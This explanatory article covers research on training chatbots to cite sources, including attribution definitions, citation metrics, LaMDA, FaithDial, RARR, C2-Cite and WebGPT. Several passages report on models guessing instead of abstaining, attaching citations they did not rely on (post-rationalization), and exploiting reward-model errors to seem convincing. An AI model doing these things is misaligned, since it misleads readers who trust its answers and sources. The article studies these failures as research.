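# Training dialogue models to attribute factual claims to sources

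## What does it mean for a chatbot's claim to be attributed to a source?

A dialogue model, or chatbot, is a language model that holds a conversation in text. People use chatbots to look things up, but chatbots are just as fluent when they are wrong. One remedy is attribution, in which the model links a statement to an identified source, such as a web page or a passage from a document, so that readers can check the statement. Researchers have been training models to do this since the early 2020s.

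### Plausible text and guessing

The problem goes back to pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Pre-training uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. This objective doesn't distinguish true continuations from ones that merely sound right. The parameters end up storing facts, because facts help with prediction, but they don't record which document each fact came from. So if a user asks for a source, the model can only produce more plausible text. Early versions of ChatGPT commonly gave broken links and made-up titles and authors, as *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes.

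Models also guess when they could decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It is closed-book: the model gets a short factual question with no documents and no search tool, plus an instruction to answer only if confident. A second model then grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect, while an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With $p$ partial answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, the "hallucination rate" is

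$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to get right.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in this sense on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. These rates leave out the questions a model answered correctly, so they are not the share of its answers that are wrong, which matters when comparing models. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and gets 58% of the questions right, which works out to about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50%, and its overall score (right answers minus wrong ones) implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred questions. Opus therefore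 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Jackson and colleagues, following earlier work, blame models' guessing on the way developers test them. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. That would make guessing a product of training, which fits the variation between models. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for its previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

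The current version has 3,000 questions and still allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The figures therefore describe a model that answers from its parameters alone, whereas many deployed chatbots can search the web. Searching does not solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misjudges what it doesn't know will also search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should.

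### The training vocabulary

Retrieval means fetching text from a search engine or document store and putting it in the model's input before it writes. Answering this way is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can then take a fact from a page and cite that page, instead of reconstructing the fact. Whether it does so depends on further training, and there are four standard tools for this. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used all four on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web.

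**Imitation**, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on examples of the wanted output. It is also called behaviour cloning when the examples are a person's actions. Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions through a text-only browser, and trained the model to issue the same search, click, scroll and quote commands. They did not expect imitation alone to make a model much better than the people it imitates.

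**A reward model** scores answers. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a separate model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a single number $r$, scaled so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. The reward model learns what the raters liked and has no independent way to check whether an answer is true.

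In reinforcement learning, the model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With too much of this training, the model learns to give answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken, so Nakano and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for diverging from the imitation-trained model.

**Best-of-n reranking** uses the same scores without any extra training. The system samples n answers (4, 16 or 64 for WebGPT) and shows the one with the highest score, so every question takes n answers' worth of computing.

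### "According to the source"

Training or testing a model on attribution requires deciding whether a source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) formally defines this relationship as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The definition centers on whether an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source and *s* is the statement.

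In conversation that test needs some preparation. Suppose a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the chatbot answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". No source can support that sentence as it stands, because it doesn't establish who "he" is or when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test a spelled-out paraphrase, which linguists call an explicature: George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A sentence is AIS if it meets four conditions:

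1. The system supplies *P*, some identified part of a larger collection of text.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. Its explicature is a statement that stands on its own, which rules out questions such as "Have you heard that album?"
4. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*" followed by the explicature.

The date of the conversation counts as part of the context, since whether "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on when it is said. The source need not contain the statement word for word. A Wikipedia paragraph with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date is enough to support the claim about his age when the album came out, because the hearer can do the subtraction.

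Human annotators apply the definition in two stages. They first read the conversation and the reply, without the source, and judge whether everything in the reply is clear. They see the source only if the reply passes, and then judge whether it supports all of the information in the reply. A reply fails this second stage if its wording is misleading or a detail differs slightly from the source. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because people who can see it fill the gaps in a vague reply without noticing. This happens easily in dialogue, which is full of pronouns and fragments. If the chatbot had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", the reply would fail the first stage, because it is unclear which band it means.

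The experiments showed that it was useful to score interpretability separately from attribution. On a set of question-answering conversations, a small model that was given the source passage but not fine-tuned scored 83% on attribution, close to the best result of 88%. But that score covers only the replies annotators could interpret, which were just 43% of the total. Fine-tuning raised that share to 99%. Models that weren't given the passage scored only 22% to 25% on attribution, as they should if the measure works.

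In Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of chats based on Wikipedia text, annotators found that only 16% of the interpretable human-written replies were attributable to the given sentence, compared with 92% for a model trained to stay close to it. Imitating ordinary conversation therefore looks like a poor way to teach attribution, and the training examples have to come from people who are deliberately sourcing what they write.

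People also sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Pairs of annotators agreed on attribution 89% of the time for the question-answering data, but agreed with two experts only 78% of the time on a smaller sample. Many of the disagreements were about names. For example, when a reply concerned John Mayer and the document mentioned only "mayer", the annotators tended to accept the attribution, while the experts did not.

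### Supported, true and faithful

AIS leaves out whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues did this on purpose, and suggest measuring the quality of sources separately. The definition also leaves out whether the model used the source at all. A citation is faithful if the model in fact relied on the cited text when it produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question of Germany's capital, and their example extends to the other ways in which these properties come apart:

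| Claim | Cited text | Origin of the claim | Supported | True | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | the cited text | yes | yes | yes |
| Berlin | "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | the model's parameters; citation added to fit | yes | yes | no |
| Berlin | "Berlin has the best night-life" | the model's parameters; citation added to fit | no | yes | no |
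| Berlin | "The German parliament meets in Berlin" | the cited text | no | yes | yes |
| Bonn | an outdated page: "Germany's capital is Bonn" | the cited text | yes | no | yes |

In the parliament case, the source doesn't establish which city is the capital, because a parliament can meet elsewhere. The Dutch parliament meets in The Hague, for example, but the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. Wallat and colleagues would not call that citation faithful, because their definition requires support as well as reliance. It is more useful to treat support and reliance separately, since a model can fail at either one alone.

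"Supported" is also used in different ways. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. Their measure therefore partly reflects whether answers are true, but only as far as the raters' own knowledge allows, and they still concluded that not all supported claims are true.

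Unfaithful citations are the hardest of these failures to see, because the reader gets the same answer and citation in the first two rows of the table. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, in which the model answers from its parameters and then attaches whatever passage seems to match. An experimenter has to manipulate the passages to detect it.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter open model that had answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article on Ledger. They added four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead of the Ledger article, which was still available to it.

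This happened for 14% to 15% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on another, and 3% on questions based on other web pages. These figures measure how easily a few stray words can redirect a citation. They are good evidence of shallow matching, but they don't measure how often citations are unfaithful in normal use. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% in a similar test, but they used a much larger model and counted only the answers in which the planted words reappeared.

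Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited much more faithfully, as one would expect when the reward does not depend on the citations. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points.

### Counting good citations

Support is the property researchers most often measure. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) turned the AIS test into two scores for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

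An answer might make four claims, three of which carry one citation each, with two of those citations supporting their claims. Recall is 2/4, because the uncited claim counts as a failure along with the one whose citation doesn't support it. Precision is 2/3, because two of the three citations support their claims. Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 4/7, or about 0.57.

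Either score is easy to inflate on its own. Deleting the bad citation raises precision to 2/2 without giving the reader any more support. A model that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but low precision. Neither score would change if one of the supported claims were false, or if the model had never used the pages it cites.

Attribution scores depend partly on how claims are counted and which ones need a source. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim, even if it makes several. They want a source for every statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not to another. They exempt questions to the user and the chatbot's remarks about itself.

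Partial support normally gets no credit, except when a sentence's sources together support all of it. For example, suppose a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count towards precision. Without this exception, a model would score lower for combining sources.

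### Readers and raters

One reason the early papers give for training models to cite is that readers can check the answer. Menick and colleagues had their model, GopherCite, show a verbatim quotation next to each answer, because finding the relevant sentence in a whole web page takes time. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) likewise wanted users to be able to judge a reply by the reliability of its source.

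The other reason is that a reward model is only as good as the comparisons it learns from. A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is accurate will tend to pick the more convincing one, and reinforcement learning would then make the model more convincing but not necessarily more accurate. Nakano and colleagues required references so that raters could judge accuracy "without engaging in a difficult and subjective process of independent research". They add that checking an unsourced answer often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

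Both reasons require support, but neither strictly requires faithfulness. A reader who wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital needs a page that establishes it, whether or not the model got the fact from that page. Menick and colleagues say they do not try to guarantee that the evidence their model gives is the reason for its claim. Wallat and colleagues object that documents in law and medicine can be too complex for a simple check of support. Readers in those fields rely partly on the belief that the model worked from the cited text, and that belief is false when the citation is unfaithful.

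## How can a model learn by imitation to check and correct its own draft?

One way to teach a model to source its statements is to train it to imitate people doing so. They can research a question and write the answer, as WebGPT's demonstrators did, or they can correct a reply the model has already written. Google tried the second approach on a large scale with LaMDA, a family of dialogue models it described in January 2022. The largest had 137 billion parameters.

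Thoppilan and colleagues had already trained LaMDA to give sensible, interesting and safe replies, and they wanted to improve its factual accuracy without undoing that training. Starting from a draft let them add research as a separate step after the model had written its reply.

### Repairing LaMDA's replies

The training data came from crowdworkers, people hired to do small tasks online. Some chatted with LaMDA and steered the conversation towards factual matters, while others reviewed records of earlier conversations turn by turn. For each of LaMDA's replies, the crowdworker considered whether it made a claim that might need a source, whether the claim was about something other than the character LaMDA was playing, and whether it went beyond common sense. If any answer was no, the crowdworker marked the reply as good. For example, a claim about when Julius Caesar was born needed a source,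 but LaMDA's claim to have baked three cakes last week did not.

Crowdworkers also skipped the research if three of them knew a claim to be true. Liu and colleagues' later rule is stricter and requires a source even for "The Pope is Catholic". The looser rule saves work, but crowdworkers would miss a mistake that most people share.

When a claim needed checking, the crowdworker typed queries into a "toolset", which combined a search system, a calculator and a translator. The toolset took a line of text and returned a list of short texts, with a URL for each snippet from the open web. The crowdworker could search several times, and then rewrote the reply so that its claims had sources, adding the URLs of any web pages used. LaMDA would later call the same toolset, so the crowdworkers never relied on anything, such as the layout of a web page, that the model wouldn't receive.

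LaMDA's training data for imitation consisted of 4,000 dialogues with 40,000 turns. In another 1,000 dialogues with 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labelled the model's queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect. LaMDA learned from those labels to score and rank possible next steps, so the method was not purely imitation.

### The research loop

Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned LaMDA on two tasks. In one, the input is the conversation so far plus the draft reply, and the output is a search query. In the other, the input also includes the query and a snippet that the toolset returned, and the output is either another query or a finished reply. Each output begins with a label for its recipient, "TS" for the toolset or "User" for the person, and the surrounding software sends the text to that recipient.

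Suppose the draft says that the tennis player Rafael Nadal is 31. The model outputs "TS, Rafael Nadal's age", and the toolset (TS) returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". Given the draft, the query and the result, the model outputs "User, He is 35 years old right now". It could also have looked up something else before replying, such as Nadal's favourite song. No hand-written rule determines how much research a reply needs. The loop continues until the model addresses the user or reaches the maximum number of rounds set by the developers.

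In a longer example, one of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praised them and added that Gascoigne had inspired Miró. This plausible claim doesn't fit the dates, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and got a snippet from an Australian gallery's website about how late in life Gascoigne had begun to exhibit. It then sent the same query again and got the next result in the ranking, another passage from the same page, which mentioned that she had practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before she turned to sculpture. Neither snippet mentioned Miró. In its final reply, the model called her life inspiring, told the user about the flower arrangement and gave the page's URL.

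LaMDA found no support for the claim about Miró and replaced it with a different claim that had a source, without establishing that the original was false. Switching claims like this works well in small talk, but if the researcher had asked which artists Gascoigne influenced, a fact about flower arrangement would not have answered the question.

### How much the research stage helped

To test LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues took 784 turns from an existing collection of conversations, had the model write the next reply to each, and asked three crowdworkers to rate it. "Groundedness" is the share of replies making claims about the external world whose claims known sources support. "Informativeness" has the same numerator but divides by all replies, including ones like "That's a great idea". The results for the largest model were:

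| Stage of training | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies that make claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| + quality and safety fine-tuning | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| + research fine-tuning | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

The last two columns follow from the first two, because dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make claims.

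Groundedness rose by 15 points in all, 10 of which came from the quality and safety fine-tuning, before the model had learned to search. This may be because training for "sensible" replies was partly training for accurate ones. Crowdworkers rating quality were told to mark a reply as not making sense if anything in it seemed off, including if it seemed factually wrong.

The research stage added the other 5 points, but the table suggests that this was mostly because LaMDA made more supported claims, rather than fewer unsupported ones. Replies with supported claims rose from about 50 to 62 per hundred, while replies with unsupported claims fell only from 24 to 23, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 784 replies.

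Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write replies. LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools, but on both measures it was far behind crowdworkers who had tools like its own. The researchers caution that this human baseline may be weak, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies. But in Google's announcement of the results, the researchers note that they designed the test set to be especially difficult.

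Fine-tuning could make up for a much smaller model size. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 64.6% after all the fine-tuning, compared with 57.9% for the 137-billion-parameter model with pre-training alone.

### What "citation accuracy" counted

Thoppilan and colleagues also report a "citation accuracy" of 65%. They define this as the share of replies that give the URLs of their sources, among replies that make explicit claims about the external world, excluding well-known facts such as "horses have four legs". It doesn't measure whether the cited page supports the claim.

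In one sample conversation, a user asked LaMDA how many apples remain if someone starts with 184,624 and gives away 18,371. LaMDA replied that 6 were left and gave the URL of a page on a homework-help site. The right answer is 166,253, but a reply like this would count as a success when measuring citation accuracy.

Groundedness doesn't measure whether a cited page supports the claim, because the raters checked claims by running their own searches. A link that wouldn't open counted against a reply, but a link to an irrelevant page didn't necessarily, if the rater could confirm the claim elsewhere. So LaMDA's results include neither citation precision nor citation recall as Liu and colleagues later defined them. The 65% is best read as a rough upper limit on recall.

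Other tests showed how the method failed in longer conversations. When LaMDA was set up with a one-line greeting to play Mount Everest, about 30% of its responses contained facts that crowdworkers could not attribute to known sources. Still, 65% of its responses in this role were helpful, compared with 18% for the pre-trained model.

In another conversation, a user asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA twice answered correctly that there was no such landing. A few turns later, the user asked what Gagarin had collected in space, and LaMDA answered that he had brought back moon rock. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their progress was limited to simple factual questions.

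### Training on conversations that people have corrected

LaMDA is trained to imitate corrections. A simpler alternative is to train a model on conversations whose replies already draw on a source, so there is less to correct.

The test turns for LaMDA came from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), the best-known collection of this kind. It contains 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers on 1,365 topics, from commuting to Gouda cheese. One person, the apprentice, was curious about the topic. The other, the wizard, saw Wikipedia passages that a search system had found using the topic and the last two turns. For each reply, the wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence and wrote something based on it, or chose an option for using none.

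A model trained on these conversations learns to choose a sentence and then write a reply from it. On topics that also appeared in the training data, the best model picked the same sentence as the human wizard only about 25% of the time, compared with 3% for random choice. Some of its other choices may have been just as good, since several sentences can suit the same moment in a conversation.

The replies were a bigger problem. Rashkin and colleagues had found that few were attributable to the chosen sentence. The instructions help explain this. Dinan and colleagues told the wizards to be fun and engaging and not to parrot the text, so the wizards chatted about themselves.

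Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) audited the collection for *FaithDial* and judged only 20.9% of the wizards' replies to be fully supported by the text the wizards had been given. (They call such replies "faithful", meaning that the text supports them, not that the writer relied on it.) They then had ten trained crowdworkers edit the conversations. In one conversation, the apprentice wants to learn to surf, is afraid of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard claims to love surfing, while the edited wizard explains that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks, and uses the source to describe how surfers ride a wave.

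The editors followed a few rules:

- Replace unsupported information with supported information, in fresh wording and not copied from the source.
- If the source doesn't answer the question, admit this and offer something relevant from it.
- Add some content to empty replies such as "That's nice".

The editors changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also had to change 28.1% of the apprentices' turns, because questions like "Where do you like to surf?" no longer made sense after the replies were edited. New raters judged 94.4% of a sample of 500 edited replies to be supported.

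Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a small language model from Google, on the original and edited data separately and had people rate 200 replies from each version. The share of replies with unsupported content fell from 55.8% with the original data to 23.2% with the edited data, even though the edited collection is only about a third as large. Among the supported replies, the average score for engagingness rose from 1.72 to 2.33 on a four-point scale.

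Dziri and colleagues trained an automatic judge on the edits, and by its measure the share of unsupported replies fell from 46.5% to 4.3%. The judge ranked the models in the same order as the human raters did, but it missed most of the remaining unsupported replies.

These models are given the relevant passage along with the conversation and don't search, so their scores are not comparable with LaMDA's. The two projects also differ in what they correct, since LaMDA's crowdworkers left claims about an invented character in place, while FaithDial's editors removed them. FaithDial's stricter rule suits a chatbot that people consult for information, but it would prevent a chatbot from playing a character such as a talking Mount Everest.

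### Revising a draft without training

A large enough model can also learn to repair drafts from a few examples in its input, without any fine-tuning. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, did this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. RARR stands for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision", and the draft can come from any model. The procedure is:

1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the draft that needs checking.
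2. Google Search finds five web pages for each question, and a smaller model picks out the most relevant passage of up to four sentences.
3. PaLM works out what the draft and the passage each imply about the question, and judges whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the draft with as few changes as possible. The system throws away very large edits.

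Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each question. The output is the revised text along with up to five passages as evidence.

One of PaLM's examples is about how breathing alternates between the nostrils. The draft states that the switch happens about every 45 minutes during sleep. A passage from a web page gives a general average of about two hours, and the correction changes the draft's figure to two hours. But the passage doesn't mention sleep, so a strict annotator might not accept that it supports the corrected sentence.

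Asking questions matters because a search for a claim in its own words tends to find pages that agree with it. Gao and colleagues also tried using the draft's own sentences as search queries. The sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches" found an article that repeated the claim. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

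A system could get a perfect score for attribution by deleting the draft and pasting in a web page, which is trivially attributable to itself. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the draft $x$ survives in the revision $y$:

$$\text{preservation} = I \times \max\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\,0\right)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if human annotators judge that the revision completely preserves the intent of the draft, and 0 otherwise. $\text{Lev}(x,y)$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn $x$ into $y$.

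Gao and colleagues directly compared LaMDA's research stage with RARR on draft answers to questions in a conversation. LaMDA raised the share of attributable sentences from 16% to 27%, and RARR raised it from 13% to 28%. The starting points differ because each system retrieves its own evidence. But RARR preserved the intent of 96% of the answers, and LaMDA only 21%. For instance, one draft about an Indian pay commission gave 2016 as the year of its report. RARR changed the year to 2015, while LaMDA replaced the whole draft with a remark about minimum salaries.

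The Gascoigne conversation was therefore typical of LaMDA's research stage, which often changes the subject instead of correcting the mistake. Gao and colleagues point out that nobody had trained LaMDA to preserve its drafts, and that giving up some of a draft for better attribution can be reasonable in a conversation with many acceptable replies. That defence is weaker for this test, where every draft was an answer to a question.

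RARR has the opposite weakness. It tends to keep a claim even when it finds no evidence for it. After revision, at most 43% of sentences were attributable on any of the three kinds of draft. Its edits are also local. One draft argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers on a hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed five fingers to four but left the conclusion alone. In another case, it changed the network on which a 1980s television series had aired, because it found a page from a channel that shows the reruns.

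Gao and colleagues showed that better revision was possible by editing 30 drafts by hand until every sentence was attributable, while still achieving a preservation score of 88%. Work on the problem has continued, and *RARR* was still a standard point of comparison in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025).

### Citation markers that represent documents

Much of the later supervised work omits the draft. The model receives a question and several numbered passages, and learns to write an answer with citation markers in a single pass. Developers also now often have a stronger language model write the example answers, and use rules to filter out the bad ones.

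*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that better examples are not enough. A citation marker is usually a bracketed number, which a pre-trained model treats as a generic placeholder. Because the same number refers to a different passage in every conversation, the model has only a weak link between the marker and the passage it cites.

Their solution is to build the link into the marker. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. C2-Cite turns each marker into a single token and sets its embedding to the average of the embeddings of all $N$ tokens in the passage it refers to:

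$$\mathbf{c}_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{e}_j^{(i)}$$

As the model writes, a small added component called the citation router looks at the model's internal state $\mathbf{h}_t$ at each position and estimates whether an ordinary word or a citation belongs there. For a word, the model proceeds as usual. For a citation, it converts the state into a vector $\mathbf{z}_t$ and compares this with every marker. The probability of citing passage $i$ is

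$$p_i=\frac{e^{\,\mathbf{c}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_t}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathbf{c}_k\cdot\mathbf{z}_t}}$$

so the most similar passage is the most likely choice. Training rewards the correct decision at both points. It also pushes the model to pay attention to recent markers as it continues, so that the cited passage influences the next sentence.

Yu and colleagues tested this on ALCE, a benchmark with three sets of questions, where an automatic support checker scores the citations. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. With the best of their training sets, the average citation F1 was 32.8% using ordinary markers and 53.2% using C2-Cite, slightly above the best earlier method's 50.3%. When they removed the passage-based embeddings but kept everything else, F1 on one set of questions fell from 75.3% to 48.8%, which is good evidence that the markers themselves cause the improvement.

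An average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would produce identical markers. The rest of the model still processes the full passages, but the final comparison is closer to a test of whether a passage shares the claim's topic than of whether it supports the claim.

Learning to cite can also make answers worse. Yu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on answers with citations gave fewer correct answers than one fine-tuned on the same answers without them. They suggest that the citation markers disrupt writing patterns from pre-training. C2-Cite raised average correctness from 22.1% to 24.3%. But on questions that call for a list of answers, switching from Yu and colleagues' worst training set to their best raised its citation F1 from 18.5% to 29.6% and lowered correctness from 16.6% to 13.8%. Prompting the model without fine-tuning gave 18.6% correctness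 on these questions.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

C2-Cite adds citations as it writes, while RARR finds evidence after the text is finished. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches using four methods of each kind: plain prompting, fine-tuning, retrieval, and a more elaborate retrieval-based method. All but one of the methods used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

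They scored the citations against a reference list of correct ones for each question. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall against that list, and "coverage" is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. These measures differ from the citation precision and recall of Liu and colleagues, because a citation that supports its claim but is missing from the list counts as wrong. The main results were:

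| Test set | Task | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | questions with short passages | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | questions about long documents | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS | sentences from scientific papers | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER | short factual claims | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

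Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, by a wide margin on two. Citing while writing was clearly more correct only on FEVER. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

Human evaluation also favored adding citations after writing. Two annotators from a university library read 100 responses for each combination of method and test set. They judged that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Invented or out-of-list citations were common with both methods, at 37% and 41% respectively.

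These numbers support only cautious conclusions. Coverage and recall are defined in almost the same way, but the FEVER results show that they can't be the same measure. A recall of 27% would cap the harmonic mean at 43%, even with perfect precision, but the reported figure is 94%. The methods also differ in more than when they cite. On FEVER, the methods that cite afterwards were given a fixed statement and only had to find a source for it, while the others also had to write the statement. The elaborate method for citing afterwards runs repeated rounds of searching and checking, which might help a model that cites while writing just as much.

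Yu and colleagues also ran that elaborate method on ALCE, with a similar Llama model, and got a different result. The method averaged a citation F1 of 29.6%, below the 35.3% of a simple prompt asking the model to cite as it wrote. It did worse on two of the three question sets and better on the third. They scored citations with a support checker instead of a reference list, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two studies don't establish that either order is better in general.

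The evidence that retrieval helps is much clearer. When Saxena and colleagues gave retrieved text to the models that cite while writing, correctness on FEVER rose from 27% to 77%, and coverage on LongBench-Cite rose from 11% to 58%. Both gains are at least as large as the biggest difference due to when the models cited.

A citation can't be faithful if a search finds the page only after the model has drafted the claim. Citing while writing makes a faithful citation possible, but Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with planted words shows that it doesn't guarantee one. LaMDA could cite either way. It took the fact about flower arrangement from the page it cited, but if the claim about Miró had been true and a search had confirmed it, LaMDA would have added the citation after drafting the claim.

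## How do human preferences train a model to support its answers?

A model that learns only by imitating sourced answers gets no feedback on the answers it writes itself. Preference training provides this feedback through a reward model trained on human preferences, which scores the model's own answers. Developers use the scores to adjust the model or to choose among its answers. Because raters tend to reject answers whose sources don't back them up, the model learns to support its claims without anyone having to tell it which citation was wrong.

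Later training of this kind built on three systems from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow.

### Collecting quotations in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT answers a question in two phases. In the first, it browses the web by writing commands to search Bing, follow a numbered link, scroll, go back or find a phrase on the page. Before each command, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the page and its past actions. Each step starts from a fresh context, so this summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps.

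The model collects evidence with the "Quote" command. It writes the command followed by some text, and the software looks for that text on the current page. If the text is there, the software saves it as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. Otherwise it saves nothing, so the model can't invent a quotation. Browsing ends when the model gives a command to stop, or when it reaches a limit on the number of commands or the total length of its references.

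In the second phase, the model receives only the question and the saved quotations, and writes an answer that cites them by number. It can't return to the pages, so if it read a useful fact but didn't quote it, it has to leave the fact out or reconstruct it from its parameters.

One test question asked why people decided that certain words were "bad". The model saved five extracts, three of them from the same Vermont Public Radio page, and cited two of those three. The answer's claim that each word has a different history closely follows one of the extracts. But its opening sentence, which says we have all been taught not to use certain words in public, has no citation. That sentence would count as a failure under Liu and colleagues' citation recall, but Nakano and colleagues told their raters to accept common knowledge as supported.

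A pre-trained model can't reliably produce commands in the right format, so it was first trained to imitate human demonstrations. Contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations using a graphical version of the browser, spending about 15 minutes on each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. They also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, mostly written by models, at about 10 minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Five of the 56 contractors produced about half the data, so the reward model learned largely from the judgement of a few people.

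### Turning comparisons into a reward

To compare two answers, a rater reads each one with its references, rates how trustworthy the sources are, marks how well they support each claim, and then gives an overall verdict. The instructions for this verdict rank unsupported information as the most important criterion, followed by whether the answer addresses the core question. Coherence and citation errors rank lower.

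Training used only the overall verdict, reduced to "better", "worse" or "equal". For most of the project, raters could skip the detailed steps nine times out of ten. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the detailed judgements, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

Under the preference formula given earlier, the difference between two answers' scores, $r_A - r_B$, is the logit of the probability $P$ that people prefer A, or $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible:

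$$L = -\,y\ln P-(1-y)\ln(1-P)$$

Here $P$ is the model's prediction, and $y$ is 1 if the rater preferred A, 0 if the rater preferred B and ½ for a tie. If the model scores A one point above B, then $P=0.73$, and the loss is 0.31 if the rater preferred A and 1.31 if the rater preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores much harder, and in the opposite direction.

Nakano and colleagues trained on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points.

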